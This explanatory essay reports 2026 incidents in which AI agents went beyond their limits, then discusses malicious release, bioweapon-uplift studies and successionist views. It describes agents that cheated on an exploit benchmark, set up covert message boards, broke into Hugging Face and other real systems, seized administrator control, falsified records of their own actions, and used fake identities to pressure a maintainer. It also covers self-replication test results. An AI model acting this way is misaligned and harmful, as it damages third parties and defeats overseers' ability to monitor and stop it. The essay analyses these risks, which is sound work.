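In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. The trouble had begun two months earlier, during training. OpenAI ran its agents in isolated virtual computers called "sandboxes", and intended many of them to have no contact with the internet or with one another. On 12 May an agent needed a file it could not reach, so it left a note in a shared software store asking other agents to upload the file. Others found the note and left their own, turning the store into a message board. By 26 May some agents had also found a way onto the internet.

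OpenAI's technical report shows that people had several chances to intervene. Around 26 May an internal team saw an agent using the message board and found cases of forbidden internet access. On 27 June an alert led staff to the same activity, and the on-call responders advised that the test could continue. In early July the agents' traffic knocked the software store offline. OpenAI found that somebody or something had taken administrator control of the store, so it rebuilt the store and resumed testing on 7 July. The rebuild happened to erase the message board, but the leaders handling the response did not realise that the board existed or that the agents' messages mattered. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these events as warnings that the company missed or failed to act on.

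Agents set up a new board on 8 July. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents used it over the next five days and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. They divided up the work, and one agent sent hundreds of assignments to others. Some agents ran experiments that might help the others, even though this risked failing their own tasks. Roughly 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, which reached the company's production systems between 11 and 13 July. They ran commands on 41 of its servers and downloaded four private collections of code. Agents then turned to OpenAI's network and by 19 July had administrator control of a research cluster.

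Hugging Face noticed the intrusion itself and announced it on 16 July. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert on 19 July, eleven days after the new board appeared. OpenAI connected the two events the next day, nearly ten weeks after the first note in May.

The agents were apparently trying to pass a test. They were working on ExploitGym, a set of 898 exercises in breaking into practice targets, each of which hides a piece of text as proof of success. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the exercises, and these made up 93 per cent of the exercises that agents discussed on the board. METR found that agents which joined in usually had an exercise that was impossible because of a design mistake. Within hours they had worked out the hidden text by cheating, but in their written reasoning they assumed that the scoring program would also check how they had obtained it. METR concluded that they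 attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked, while OpenAI gives more weight to the explanation that they were looking for solutions. The scoring program did not check how agents obtained the text, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

Fortune (2026) reports that a Hugging Face employee who helped write the company's account said the agent "wasn't trying to break things". Some agents did recognise a limit as they reasoned. One described the attack as "arguably unauthorized" and then returned to the goal. In another case, an agent paused before running code on Hugging Face's systems, and a second agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline.

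These findings about motive depend on the reasoning that models write out before they act, which may be incomplete. METR's investigators spent six days at OpenAI and took no payment but accepted free use of its models. They had to leave much of the reading to AI agents that were often unreliable. OpenAI could redact confidential material, but METR states that, except where noted in the text, no redaction hid anything important to its conclusions.

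The breach clearly shows a misjudged goal and action out of bounds. The evidence on persistence is more mixed. The agents that set up the second message board ran on a model OpenAI had trained while the first board was open, so erasing that board had not removed the habit. On 19 July agents running on a different model found keys that earlier agents had left in shared storage and used them to regain administrator control, so no single agent had to survive for the intrusion to continue.

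However, the agents did not resist OpenAI's shutdown once it began. Staff ended the tests on 20 July and removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created. They stopped all use and training of the main model by 25 July. Four days later they found and shut down another version of a model from the same family. The recovery worked, but it took longer than flipping a single switch, and OpenAI had to find everything it was running.

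The agents' growth was limited. They gained access to more computers and, by pooling their work, reached results that none could have reached alone. But their numbers rose because OpenAI kept starting new batches, not because they copied themselves.

### Real companies behind a simulated exercise

The news prompted Anthropic to search its own records, starting on 23 July. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, reports that in six of the 141,006 test runs reviewed, a version of Anthropic's model Claude had broken into real systems, which belonged to three organisations. The earliest case dated from April. Anthropic had found all three incidents by 24 July. It reached two of the organisations, and neither had noticed anything.

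The fault was Claude's false belief that it was in a simulation without internet access. Anthropic had told it so, but a misunderstanding with Irregular, the firm that ran the test environment, had left the internet available. Claude's task was to break into a fictional company and find a hidden piece of text, so it treated the real systems it came across as part of the exercise.

Three models were involved, and they responded differently to signs that the targets were real. Claude Opus 4.7, the oldest, got into one company's systems in four runs and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. In all four runs it eventually recognised in its reasoning that the company was real, but carried on. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 real computers installed in the hour or so before an automatic filter removed it. Early in its reasoning it noted that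 this would be wrong on the real internet, but it then took the date, 2026, as proof that the setting was staged. The newest model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one, but stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

Anthropic saw no sign of a model pursuing a goal of its own, and considers the events closer to an operational failure than to misalignment. This is fair for the first hours of each run, when Claude was following its instructions. It is less convincing for Opus 4.7, which continued even after it no longer held the false belief. Anthropic suggests that more advanced models may respond better, but says three isolated cases are too few to be sure.

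This type of accident can happen simply because operators are wrong about what they have connected a machine to, even if the machine has no strange goal. Checking the connection would prevent it, but better alignment training might not.

### Disclosures through November 2026

OpenAI's technical report attributes the July breach to "a rare and unexpected confluence of events": impossible tasks, very persistent models, and messages that drew agents away from their goals. OpenAI had also switched off its usual safeguards to measure what the models could do. It later found that the instructions and software around its public products can cut the models' tendency to attack infrastructure more than a hundredfold.

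Later disclosures make it hard to call such incidents rare. Tom's Guide's *AI agents are going rogue* reports that OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations whose websites or systems its agents might have affected. Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026) lists similar incidents at other AI companies. Google confirmed that its Gemini model had hacked three companies in May, and Meta confirmed that one of its models had hacked another company. Irregular ran the tests in these cases too. On 18 June, an OpenAI agent got into an Australian government portal for health statistics, which Australia's prime minister disclosed more than three months later. The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* summarises California's lawsuit of 16 November, which alleges at least 80 incidents. No court has tested the claim, and OpenAI replies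 that every major laboratory has the same problem.

Anthropic disclosed that during a test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, Mythos 5 invented false identities to press a real software maintainer into accepting malicious code. Anthropic's review found it "very difficult" to turn the model away from the attack, even after telling it that it was on the wrong path and was dealing with real people. The model kept going, although its operators could still switch it off.

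Incidents continued after the companies published their lessons. andreyex.ru's *Gemini AI-агенты обходили защиту и атаковали реальный сайт* describes an experiment by the research company Trajectory Labs, which told AI agents never to give up and asked them for the official answers to mathematics problems that do not exist. On 20 October about 40 agents began to probe the live website of Epoch AI, the owner of the problem set. In three hours they sent 36,411 requests to a decoy set up by Epoch AI. When the researchers moved the experiment to a copy of the site, some agents noticed the switch and found the real server again. Trajectory Labs said the model was Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but Epoch AI could not confirm this. Because the agents had been told never to give up, the case is better evidence of their abilities than of how they usually behave.

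A few days later an intruder got into an internal sales tool at the software company WorkOS. Bot Mutiny's *WorkOS AI Agent Escaped Sandbox, Pulled Customer Data* (2026) reports that the first access came on 25 October and that the company noticed on 30 October, when the intruder retrieved customer records in bulk. A security researcher then came forward and said that an AI agent had left his test environment. WorkOS accepts this account, which would make the breach an accident, but the account depends on the researcher's word.

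On 18 November OpenAI disclosed that an agent had written scripts that would secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient, though it never ran them. According to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*, OpenAI suspects, but is not certain, that the behaviour was an unintended result of safety training meant to help models resist malicious instructions hidden in the text they read.

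The same article cites the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British research organisation, which counted 11.3 reported loss-of-control incidents a day in the month to 7 August, up from a previous peak of 10.5 in March. Such counts rise when more people use agents and when journalists take more interest, so they are weak evidence of whether any given agent has become more dangerous.

### Copying and growth

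A system that could copy itself onto outside computers would no longer depend on the company that made it. The UK AI Security Institute's RepliBench tests, from 2025, cover the parts of this ability: obtaining money and computing power, getting a model's weights out of its owner's systems, installing them elsewhere, and keeping the copy running. The best model in the first round, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a better than even chance of succeeding within ten attempts in 15 of 20 groups of tasks, and in 9 of 20 on the hardest versions. Models could rent cloud computers and write programs that spread themselves, but they had trouble passing identity checks and setting up copies that would last.

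By December 2025 the institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* put the success rate of two leading models on self-replication tests above 60 per cent. It also said that a real-world attempt would probably fail and that no model had spontaneously tried to copy itself. The tests use simplified settings, and a model can pass each part separately more easily than it can complete them all in a row while somebody tries to stop it.

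Both results are now old, and part of the reassurance they offered has weakened. In July agents overcame the defences of two real companies without any human direction. Other events fit the institute's account of where models struggle. Mythos 5 needed a phone number to open an email account for its package and tried several ways to get money for one, but failed. It then found a free email service that did not require a number. In December 2025 researchers working on Alibaba's ROME model noticed it attempting to mine cryptocurrency, which would have turned computing power into money. Both were small attempts to acquire resources, and neither amounted to growth.

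Investigators did not describe a model setting up a working copy of itself elsewhere in any of these cases, and Anthropic states explicitly that Claude did not. A copy would also need suitable hardware. The largest models run on specialised servers that few organisations own, so an escaped system would have to rent them, steal time on them, or persuade somebody to provide them. If it then tried to expand into factories and power stations, it would face the same shortages of robots and chips that delay human companies.

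### Whether another warning would come first

The Associated Press reports that critics of the industry blame many of the incidents on poor security at the companies. A good deal of evidence supports them. The tests at Anthropic, Google and Meta had internet connections left open by mistake, and OpenAI let its test continue after the alert of 27 June. If carelessness caused the incidents, ordinary care should prevent most of them.

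A sceptic can add that nobody has observed the later steps. The agents at OpenAI were only trying to pass a test, and they stopped when the company stopped them. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, nevertheless describes the July events as a significant loss of control, because agents took over a large part of OpenAI's own computers. A United Nations scientific panel defines loss of control as people being unable to reliably direct, constrain or stop an AI system. By that definition, OpenAI lost control for several days and then regained it, but machines could replace humans by accident only if nobody could reverse the loss.

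The reply to the sceptics is that a more serious accident might go unnoticed. OpenAI called the breach a "warning shot", and Cotra, one of METR's investigators, wrote in a personal capacity that it "might be the last one we get". The July agents were easy to investigate once anyone looked, because they crashed a server, wrote their plans on a shared board and left readable reasoning. But they also did extensive research on how to alter the records of their own actions, and METR found small false entries in about 7 per cent of the records it checked. A more capable system with the same habit might leave much less evidence. Monitoring is also improving, however. OpenAI found that the automatic reviewer in its public products would have flagged many of the dangerous actions in July.

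No known accident had gone through every step of an escape by late 2026. This may be because accidents always stop early, or because no system was yet able to finish one. A further warning would probably appear when a system tried to grow, because renting computers or paying people would leave records with rental companies, banks and workers outside the company that built it. Those records would help only if somebody realised that the customer was a machine.

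## How someone could release a dangerous system on purpose

In a malicious release, someone wants an AI system to do great harm. As far as anyone has established, nobody wanted that from the AI agents that broke into companies in 2026. To succeed, a person or group would have to want mass destruction and have the means to cause it, and defences would have to fail. Someone with only the motive or only the means, such as a skilled virologist without a grudge, is no danger to civilisation.

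### Knowledge-enabled mass destruction

Joy thought the means to release a dangerous system would soon become common. In the twentieth century, a nuclear weapon required rare materials and closely guarded information, while biological and chemical weapons tended to require large programmes. The self-replicating technologies he feared would require only knowledge. Joy called this "knowledge-enabled mass destruction" and expected "a surprising and terrible empowerment of extreme individuals".

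Joy was thinking partly of Frank Herbert's novel *The White Plague*, in which a molecular biologist avenges his family's murder by spreading a disease. He thought the world was lucky that Kaczynski, whose bombs killed three people over 17 years, had been a mathematician rather than a molecular biologist.

Knowledge is also harder to restrict than uranium, because nobody has to mine it and anyone can copy it. Joy believed that the United States gave up biological weapons because they would take enormous effort to invent, but hostile states and terrorists could then duplicate them easily. His claim that knowledge alone is enough is doubtful, and researchers did not test it in a large laboratory trial until 2025.

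### The vulnerable world hypothesis

*The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Bostrom, 2019) extends the same worry to technology in general. The philosopher Nick Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been grey, meaning mixed in their effects. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. People cannot put a ball back once they have drawn it, and Bostrom attributes the absence of a black one so far to luck rather than careful policy.

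His main example is an imaginary history in which physicists of the 1930s discover that anyone can set off a nuclear explosion with household materials. Governments could ban physics or confiscate the materials, but the secret would leak or somebody would rediscover it. Nihilists, extortionists and people acting out of curiosity would destroy cities. In reality, a bomb requires several kilograms of fissile material that is very hard to produce, but nobody could have known before doing the physics that making one would be so difficult. Only nine states have nuclear weapons.

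The hypothesis states that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". That condition has three features:

- States cannot watch people closely enough to stop nearly every individual or small group from breaking the law.
- The world has no reliable way to solve global problems that require cooperation.
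- People have a wide range of motives, and a few would destroy civilisation even at high cost to themselves.

Bostrom calls these few people the "apocalyptic residual". He says the world has a "Type-1 vulnerability" if a technology is so destructive and so easy to use that their actions make devastation extremely likely. The more damage one attack would do, the fewer people need to be capable of it to create this vulnerability.

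Bostrom considers the hypothesis an open question, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. His threshold for devastation is the death of 15 per cent of the world's population or a fall of more than half in world output lasting over a decade. Either would be well short of extinction, so the hypothesis could be true without machines being any closer to replacing humans.

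A general solution would require much stronger policing and global governance, including constant surveillance of everyone. A narrower measure could be to have a few closely monitored companies make DNA to order, so that laboratories would not need their own machines. In *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, the economist Robin Hanson (2018) responded to an early version of the idea. He doubted that technology was moving in this direction and warned against relying too heavily on governance. A government that could watch everyone would be dangerous in the wrong hands, and it might create some of the enemies it was looking for.

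### A sum with many actors

Suppose 1,000 people or groups could carry out a devastating attack, and each has a 1 in 100,000 chance of doing so each year. The chance that at least one succeeds within 30 years is 1 − (1 − 0.00001)³⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 26 per cent. If better defences cut each actor's chance a hundredfold, that 30-year chance falls to about 0.3 per cent.

The result depends heavily on the inputs. The table gives the chance of at least one successful attack in 30 years.

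| Capable actors | Yearly chance of 1 in 100,000 each | Yearly chance of 1 in 10 million each |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 0.03% |
| 1,000 | 26% | 0.3% |
| 10,000 | 95% | 3% |

Nobody knows which row or column describes the real world. The number of capable actors changes as technology spreads, and the yearly chance combines several unknowns. That chance would be 1 in 100,000 if, for example, one capable actor in 100 tried each year, one attempt in 100 produced a working weapon, and one weapon in ten got past the defences. Past attacks are little help in estimating these figures because there have been so few.

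Uncertainty about the yearly chance can also raise the total. If someone thinks that chance is equally likely to be 1 in 10,000 or 1 in a million, the 30-year figures for 1,000 actors are 95 per cent and 3 per cent, which average 49 per cent. The middle value of 1 in 100,000 gives only 26 per cent.

The sum also treats the actors as independent, but they would influence one another and share some of the same conditions. A successful attack might inspire imitators, and a failed one might frighten governments into taking better precautions. A flaw in a widely used defence would raise every actor's chance of success at once.

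### Evidence on motive

Few people seem to want mass death. David Manheim, founder of the Association for Long Term Existence and Resilience, told Transformer for *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* that people should first ask why there is so little terrorism. He answered that most people don't want to commit it, saying "They're busy." Those who do rarely also have the biological expertise and resources.

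Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, worries that AI will give people who want to do great harm the skill to do it. Transformer quotes his fear that there are many malicious people of average ability and that, given an easy way to kill millions, "sooner or later one of them will do it". His argument follows the same reasoning as the many-actors calculation and depends on the same unknown numbers.

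The Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo shows that an organised group can want to cause mass destruction. It preached a coming apocalypse, had plenty of money and recruited members with scientific training. Its attempted biological attacks in the early 1990s are not known to have killed anyone. In June 1994 members used nerve gas in the city of Matsumoto and killed several people. The police failed to stop the sect, and nine months later it released nerve gas in the Tokyo underground, killing 13 people and injuring thousands. The sect managed to carry out two deadly attacks, but even with money and scientists it caused far less destruction than it hoped for. It also expected its own followers to survive the apocalypse, so it was not trying to end humanity.

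In Critch and Tsimerman's story, some terrorists want everyone dead to punish humanity for genocide or environmental harm, others to end human suffering, and others because they enjoy the power. They mention the Voluntary Human Extinction Movement, founded in 1991, as a real group that considers human extinction a good outcome. But the movement wants people to choose extinction, and few of its sympathisers would belong in Bostrom's apocalyptic residual.

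Someone can also hate people without liking machines. Kaczynski wanted to destroy industrial society, and a world run by machines was one of the outcomes he feared.

### Evidence on means

The case for worrying about AI and biology rests largely on written tests. A METR (2026) post by one of the laboratory trial's researchers reports that in early 2025 OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94 per cent of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities. It was unclear whether such a model could help a beginner do any laboratory work.

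*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest experiment on this question. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with minimal laboratory experience worked on five tasks that together stood in for making a virus. The researchers randomly assigned 76 of them to use only the internet and 77 to use leading AI models as well, with the usual safety filters switched off. Participants received safety training and a four-hour course on using AI, but no instruction in the laboratory work. The staff who judged the results did not know which group each sample came from.

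The researchers had decided in advance to measure how many people completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2 per cent), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). A difference this small could easily be due to chance.

The AI may still have helped. People who had it got further in 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked and succeeded more often in four of the five tasks, though none of those differences was statistically significant among all participants. In an unplanned analysis that pooled the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 times (a hindrance) to 2.6 times.

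The trial was also too small to answer its main question, because the work proved harder than expected. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19 per cent without AI and 40 per cent with it. At the rates they saw, they had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary by the non-profit that ran the trial, concludes that a large effect is unlikely but that only a bigger sample could establish the size of any effect.

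The AI may have helped so little because participants lacked manual skill, which a better chatbot would not fix. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, which fits that explanation. But an analysis by the research organisations SecureBio and RAND, cited by Homeland Security Newswire, found that the models frequently gave wrong advice. Joe Torres, one of the trial's researchers, told Hindustan Times for *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* that the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong". Better models could give wrong advice less often, and the models in the trial are now more than a year old.

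AI helps beginners more with work done on a computer. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) cites a study in which novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate on computer-based biology tasks as novices with only the internet. The Hindustan Times article reports that on one virology test, experts scored 22 per cent on average, novices with AI 28 per cent, and the latest models working alone 55 to 61 per cent. The novices evidently missed much of the help the models could have given, perhaps because they could not tell good answers from bad ones. People with some university training in biology may therefore gain more than complete beginners, as the review suggests. If so, AI would first increase the number of capable actors among students and technicians rather than among the general public.

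A newer and much smaller study weakly supports the trial's result. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), published by Reflection, the developer of the AI model Beam, reports that neither Beam nor a rival model gave novices material help with a biological weapon in a planning exercise without laboratory work. The study had too few participants for statistical significance and covered only one disease, and the company was using it to help judge whether Beam was safe to release.

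Both studies cover only part of what an attacker would have to do. The trial's participants did not have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or combine the separate tasks into one project. In the RAND interview *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026), the molecular biologist Steph Guerra calls getting information from a model one small step on a long path with technical, operational and motivational barriers. That counts against Joy's claim that knowledge alone would be enough.

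Guerra's team also tested open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. The models were nearly as capable as the best commercial ones, and removing their safeguards was cheap and easy. No company monitors how an attacker uses such a model, and its developer cannot recall the downloaded copy.

Homeland Security Newswire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1* says there is no public evidence that an AI agent has started a biological weapons project by itself. People have directed agents in attacks on computers. Anthropic reported in August 2025 that a criminal had used its coding agent to steal data from at least 17 organisations and demand ransoms. That November it reported that a group it linked to the Chinese state had aimed the same tool at about 30 targets and broken into a few. By Anthropic's estimate, the AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the work, though it sometimes claimed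 to have found passwords that did not work. These attackers wanted money or secrets, which would be worthless to them if civilisation collapsed. The cases are good evidence that hostile people can use agents, but not that any of them wants mass destruction.

### Societies as immune systems

When Moravec answered Joy at Stanford with the comparison to immune systems, he allowed for some early losses. He said the first organisms had no such protection, and it evolved only after other organisms began to eat them. He expected an engineered disease, if one came, to come from a well-funded military laboratory. He thought it might do considerable damage, but that the world would then mobilise a thousand times as many people against it as had created it.

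In this account, the defence comes after the damage. Having a thousand defenders for every attacker is a great advantage if they can work in time, but a disease whose cases double every three days grows about a thousandfold in a month. Moravec also suggested that nanotechnology might cancel out biotechnology, or that people might escape disease by copying their minds into machines and ceasing to be biological. The last idea would be a poor defence against replacement by machines, because it would itself replace biological humans with machines.

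Kurzweil (2000), in *Promise and Peril*, used computer viruses as a test case. People once feared that these self-copying programs would destroy the networks they infected. Instead, engineers built an "immune system" of defensive software, and Kurzweil put the damage at less than 0.1 per cent of the benefit people get from computers. Because computer viruses rarely kill anyone, many people write them and the response is fairly relaxed. He argued that societies would respond far more intensely to something lethal.

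The comparison is more encouraging about effort than about results. Computer security improved through thousands of failures, and the victims could usually restore their files from a backup. Repeated failures against a lethal plague would kill too many people for defenders to learn that way. An average is also the wrong measure when most of the danger comes from one very bad event.

Kurzweil accepted that the dangers were real. He supported a ban on machines that can copy themselves in the natural environment, and Merkle's proposal that self-copying machines should have to fetch their instructions from a secure central computer. He opposed giving up whole fields because he thought research would move underground, where terrorists might gain a monopoly on deadly expertise.

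In Extropy Institute's *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (2000), the philosopher Max More argued that careless or hostile developers would ignore even modest limits, so open societies could protect themselves only by staying ahead of them. In his view, a country that gave up the technology alone would be disarming itself. This is a good argument against one country stopping by itself, but More assumes that being ahead helps the defender more than the attacker. An attacker who can copy a published discovery or download a model also benefits from the leaders' progress. More also dismissed genetic engineering as an insignificant danger compared with nanotechnology and runaway AI, a ranking that few biosecurity specialists would accept today.

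Joy had already argued that shields would not work. He quoted the writer Arthur C. Clarke on the missile shield the United States planned in the 1980s. Clarke thought local defences might let through only a few per cent of the missiles, but he called a shield over the whole country nonsense. Joy feared that a nanoshield could develop an autoimmune disease and attack the biosphere itself. He believed shields against engineered diseases and robots would have side effects at least as dangerous as the threats.

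The defences that governments and researchers favour in 2026 are more modest than this. RAND describes four layers: controlling access to dangerous information, keeping materials such as made-to-order DNA from attackers, detecting misuse early, and responding quickly while identifying those responsible. None of these could attack the biosphere. Two independent layers that each stopped nine in ten attempts would provide the hundredfold reduction in the many-actors sum.

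Real layers may not be independent, however. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* reports that AI agents beat the typical human expert at evading DNA order screening, so the same tool could weaken more than one layer. Homeland Security Newswire cites a warning from the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense that AI might design diseases that investigators could not trace. Deterrence would do little anyway against people willing to die.

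Governments have begun to build such defences. The United States has imposed new rules on ordering synthetic DNA. Britain is setting up an AI Biosecurity Lab to detect outbreaks earlier and speed up the development of vaccines and treatments. The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Great Britain* reports funding of £100 million from the government and up to £200 million from OpenAI and Anthropic, with much of the companies' share provided as computing and access to their models. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* describes the lab, which is too new to show results, as the first of its kind.

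Joy's side can answer that defenders must stop every attack, because a single success would be enough. That is true of an attack that reaches the whole world and from which nobody can recover. Most attacks would be smaller, and after a local outbreak, or even a terrible pandemic, the survivors could improve their defences much as Moravec expected. His analogy is less reassuring if an attacker can cause the largest disaster first, before smaller ones have led people to improve their defences.

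### Killing people does not install machines

The main weakness of malicious release as a route to replacement is that it could kill many people without leaving machines in charge. If a plague killed everyone today, humans would be extinct but not replaced, because the machines would soon stop too. An attack that killed 15 per cent of humanity, Bostrom's threshold, would leave about seven billion people in charge of whatever remained.

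The weakness would disappear once machines had an economy that could sustain itself without people. Someone could then free an AI system able to run that economy, or remove the controls from one already running it. A plague would also be enough, because the machines could keep going after people died.

That limits the years in which replacement by this route is possible. If a self-sustaining machine economy appeared in year 20 of the 30-year calculation, only the last ten years would count, and the chance would fall from 26 per cent to about 10 per cent, even if every attack killed everybody. Based on their own forecasts, Cotra would expect such an economy well within the 30 years, while Lee probably would not.

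An AI system could also start out without a machine economy if enough people worked for it. In Critch and Tsimerman's story about a copied AI, more than a few per cent but less than half of humanity sides with the machines, hoping to ally with a rising power. The story would be the same if the employee who copied the AI had acted out of hatred.

A human accomplice would remove some of the obstacles that have held back AI agents so far by passing identity checks, opening bank accounts, renting computers and answering the telephone. If the model were open-weight, nobody would have to steal its weights. A malicious release could therefore succeed, at least in the early stages, with a less capable system than an accidental escape would require. The accomplice could not supply the mines and chip factories that the machines would need later.

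Attackers' motives also make this route less likely. Somebody who only wants everyone dead has no reason to wait for a machine economy, and might strike years before machines could survive on their own. Somebody who wants AI to have a "fresh start" would have to wait, or help build the factories first. Some people favour replacement on moral grounds, but that does not mean they plan to kill for it.

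### People who mean to stay in charge

People who seek power through AI have different aims from those who hate humanity. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei (2026) distinguishes small actors, who might use AI to make biological or cyber weapons, from large actors, who might use it to establish a worldwide totalitarian government. Gizmodo reports that his headings for these are "misuse for destruction" and "misuse for seizing power".

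The passage by Kaczynski that troubled Joy describes how the second kind could end. If machines did all the work and a tiny elite controlled them, the elite would no longer need anybody else. It might exterminate the rest of humanity, persuade people to have fewer children until they died out, or keep them as contented domestic animals. Nearly everyone would lose power or die, but machines would not have completely replaced humanity, because a few people would still control them.

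Would-be rulers are more likely than terrorists to build the machine economy that could replace humans. They may control companies or states, and they have a reason to automate farms, factories and armies, since machines do not strike or refuse to fire on a crowd. A terrorist cell lacks the money and patience to do this. But the rulers intend the machines to obey them, so if the machines stopped obeying, the loss of control would be an accident, even though the rulers had built the machine economy on purpose and for a bad reason.

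## People who want machines to succeed humanity, and their arguments

Successionists would let machines succeed humanity and run the future for themselves, unlike would-be rulers, who want machines that obey them. A planned succession needs people who hold or have come to accept this view and are in a position to act on it. Advocates of succession have argued for it in books, talks and interviews since the 1980s, usually presenting it as good news.

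### From "mind children" to a "worthy successor"

Moravec's 1988 book *Mind Children* is named after his term for intelligent machines. The AI researcher Jan Kulveit (2025), in *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, quotes him calling them "our progeny" and "ourselves in more potent form". On this view, their success would be humanity's own, and people would have no more reason to mourn than parents whose children do better than they did. In *The Age of Robots*, Moravec writes that humanity will have "produced a worthy successor" or transformed itself into something new, depending on one's point of view. But for people alive at the time, it matters greatly whether they take part in the change or die out while it happens.

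Marvin Minsky, who co-founded the AI laboratory at MIT, took up Moravec's phrase in *Will Robots Inherit the Earth?* (Minsky, 1994), answering the title's question with "Yes, but they will be our children." But most of the essay is about improving people. Medicine had raised the average lifespan while the maximum stayed near 115 years, and Minsky thought human brains were close to their limits too. In memory experiments, nobody could keep learning faster than about two bits a second. At that rate, a person learning for twelve hours a day over a century would take in about three billion bits, less than a compact disc holds. Minsky proposed replacing organs as they fail, attaching electronic accessories to the brain, perhaps through millions of microscopic electrodes, and eventually replacing the whole brain. He wrote that "we'll be making ourselves into machines", and he saw little sense in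 talking of "us" and "them".

Richard Sutton of the University of Alberta helped pioneer reinforcement learning and won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing. Rifat reports in *What is the future of AI alignment?* that Sutton argued at a Toronto event in 2023 that it may be desirable, and even necessary, to give advanced AI agents autonomy one day. In a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Sutton divided the history of the universe into four stages: stars, planets, life and now designed beings. In his view, plants, animals and people copy themselves without understanding how they work, whereas designers understand their creations and can change them quickly. He thinks people should be proud to have started the fourth stage.

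Sutton has also accepted that humans might have no place in the future. He told the Wall Street Journal that there is nothing sacred about humankind, and that if people really were holding the universe back from being the best it could be, "I think it would be OK." Landymore repeats these remarks in *Top AI Industry Figures Secretly Hoping AI Will Wipe Out Humankind*. The words "Secretly Hoping" go further than Sutton did, since he spoke openly and attached a condition.

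Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, may be the most influential successionist, if other people have described his views correctly. In *Life 3.0*, the physicist Max Tegmark (2017) recalls Page and Elon Musk arguing at a party in Napa Valley on 18 July 2015. Page held that digital life is the natural and desirable next step in cosmic evolution, and that life could spread through the galaxy only in digital form. He thought the outcome would almost certainly be good if people let digital minds be free. Musk repeatedly asked why Page was so sure that digital minds wouldn't destroy everything people care about. Page worried more that fear of AI would delay the digital utopia, or that the military would take control of the technology.

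Musk's own account is harsher. Roytburg (2026) reports in *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people* that Musk testified in April 2026, in his lawsuit against OpenAI, that Page had called him a "specieist". According to Dawn's *Musk says OpenAI owes its takeoff to his connections*, Musk also said that when he asked Page what would happen if AI wiped out all humans, Page answered that this would be fine as long as AI survived. Musk was suing a competitor of his own AI company and recalling a private conversation from more than ten years before. Tegmark's account is older and supports a weaker conclusion, because Page could expect freedom for digital minds to turn out well without accepting human extinction.

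Daniel Faggella, an AI market researcher, wants people to build a "worthy successor", an AI so far above humans that they would want it to replace them. Moravec also used that phrase, though Faggella may not know it. Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026), by Sigal Samuel, describes the invitation-only symposium Faggella held on the subject at the New York Academy of Sciences in September 2025. Staff from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI attended, along with people from think tanks that help shape American AI policy. Faggella compared consciousness to a flame and humanity to the torch that carries it. He suggested that if AI could carry the flame much further and feel kinds of bliss that people cannot imagine, people should let it.

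The physicist Guillaume Verdon reached a similar view from thermodynamics. In 2022 he founded effective accelerationism, or e/acc, a movement whose supporters want technology to advance as fast as possible. He argues that the universe favours arrangements of matter that capture and use more energy, and that people should help this process along. He has written that e/acc "has no particular allegiance to the biological substrate", meaning that it is indifferent to whether future minds are made of living tissue.

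### Replacement, transformation and human control

These people want different things. Faggella wants an AI that takes humanity's place. Minsky mostly wanted people to become machines while remaining themselves. He pointed out that somebody who simply swapped brains would lose the knowledge and mental processes that made him who he was, so a replacement would have to preserve them. Sutton told Patel that the successors would be "digital intelligence or augmented humans", which allows for either outcome.

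A third position is that humans should stay largely as they are and keep control of AI. Brad Carson, a former member of Congress, defended it at Faggella's symposium, saying he wanted AI to be a tool that lets humans flourish. Faggella told him that this was probably the only room in the country where most people disagreed with him. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen is closer to Carson's view than his reputation suggests. Vox treats his listing of e/acc thinkers among his "patron saints" as support for the successionist movement, but Kulveit quotes his manifesto as saying that people will always be "the masters of technology, not mastered by technology".

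Émile Torres, a philosopher who criticises Silicon Valley's plans for the far future, thinks the word "successionism" makes this sorting harder. In *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading*, Torres (2026) complains that journalists use it only for people who would let newly built AI systems displace humanity, "like an invasive species let loose on an island", and not for those who want to become the superior beings themselves by enhancing their bodies or copying their minds into computers. Many in this second group reject AI successionism, so readers may mistake them for defenders of humanity, although ordinary humans might not survive their plan either.

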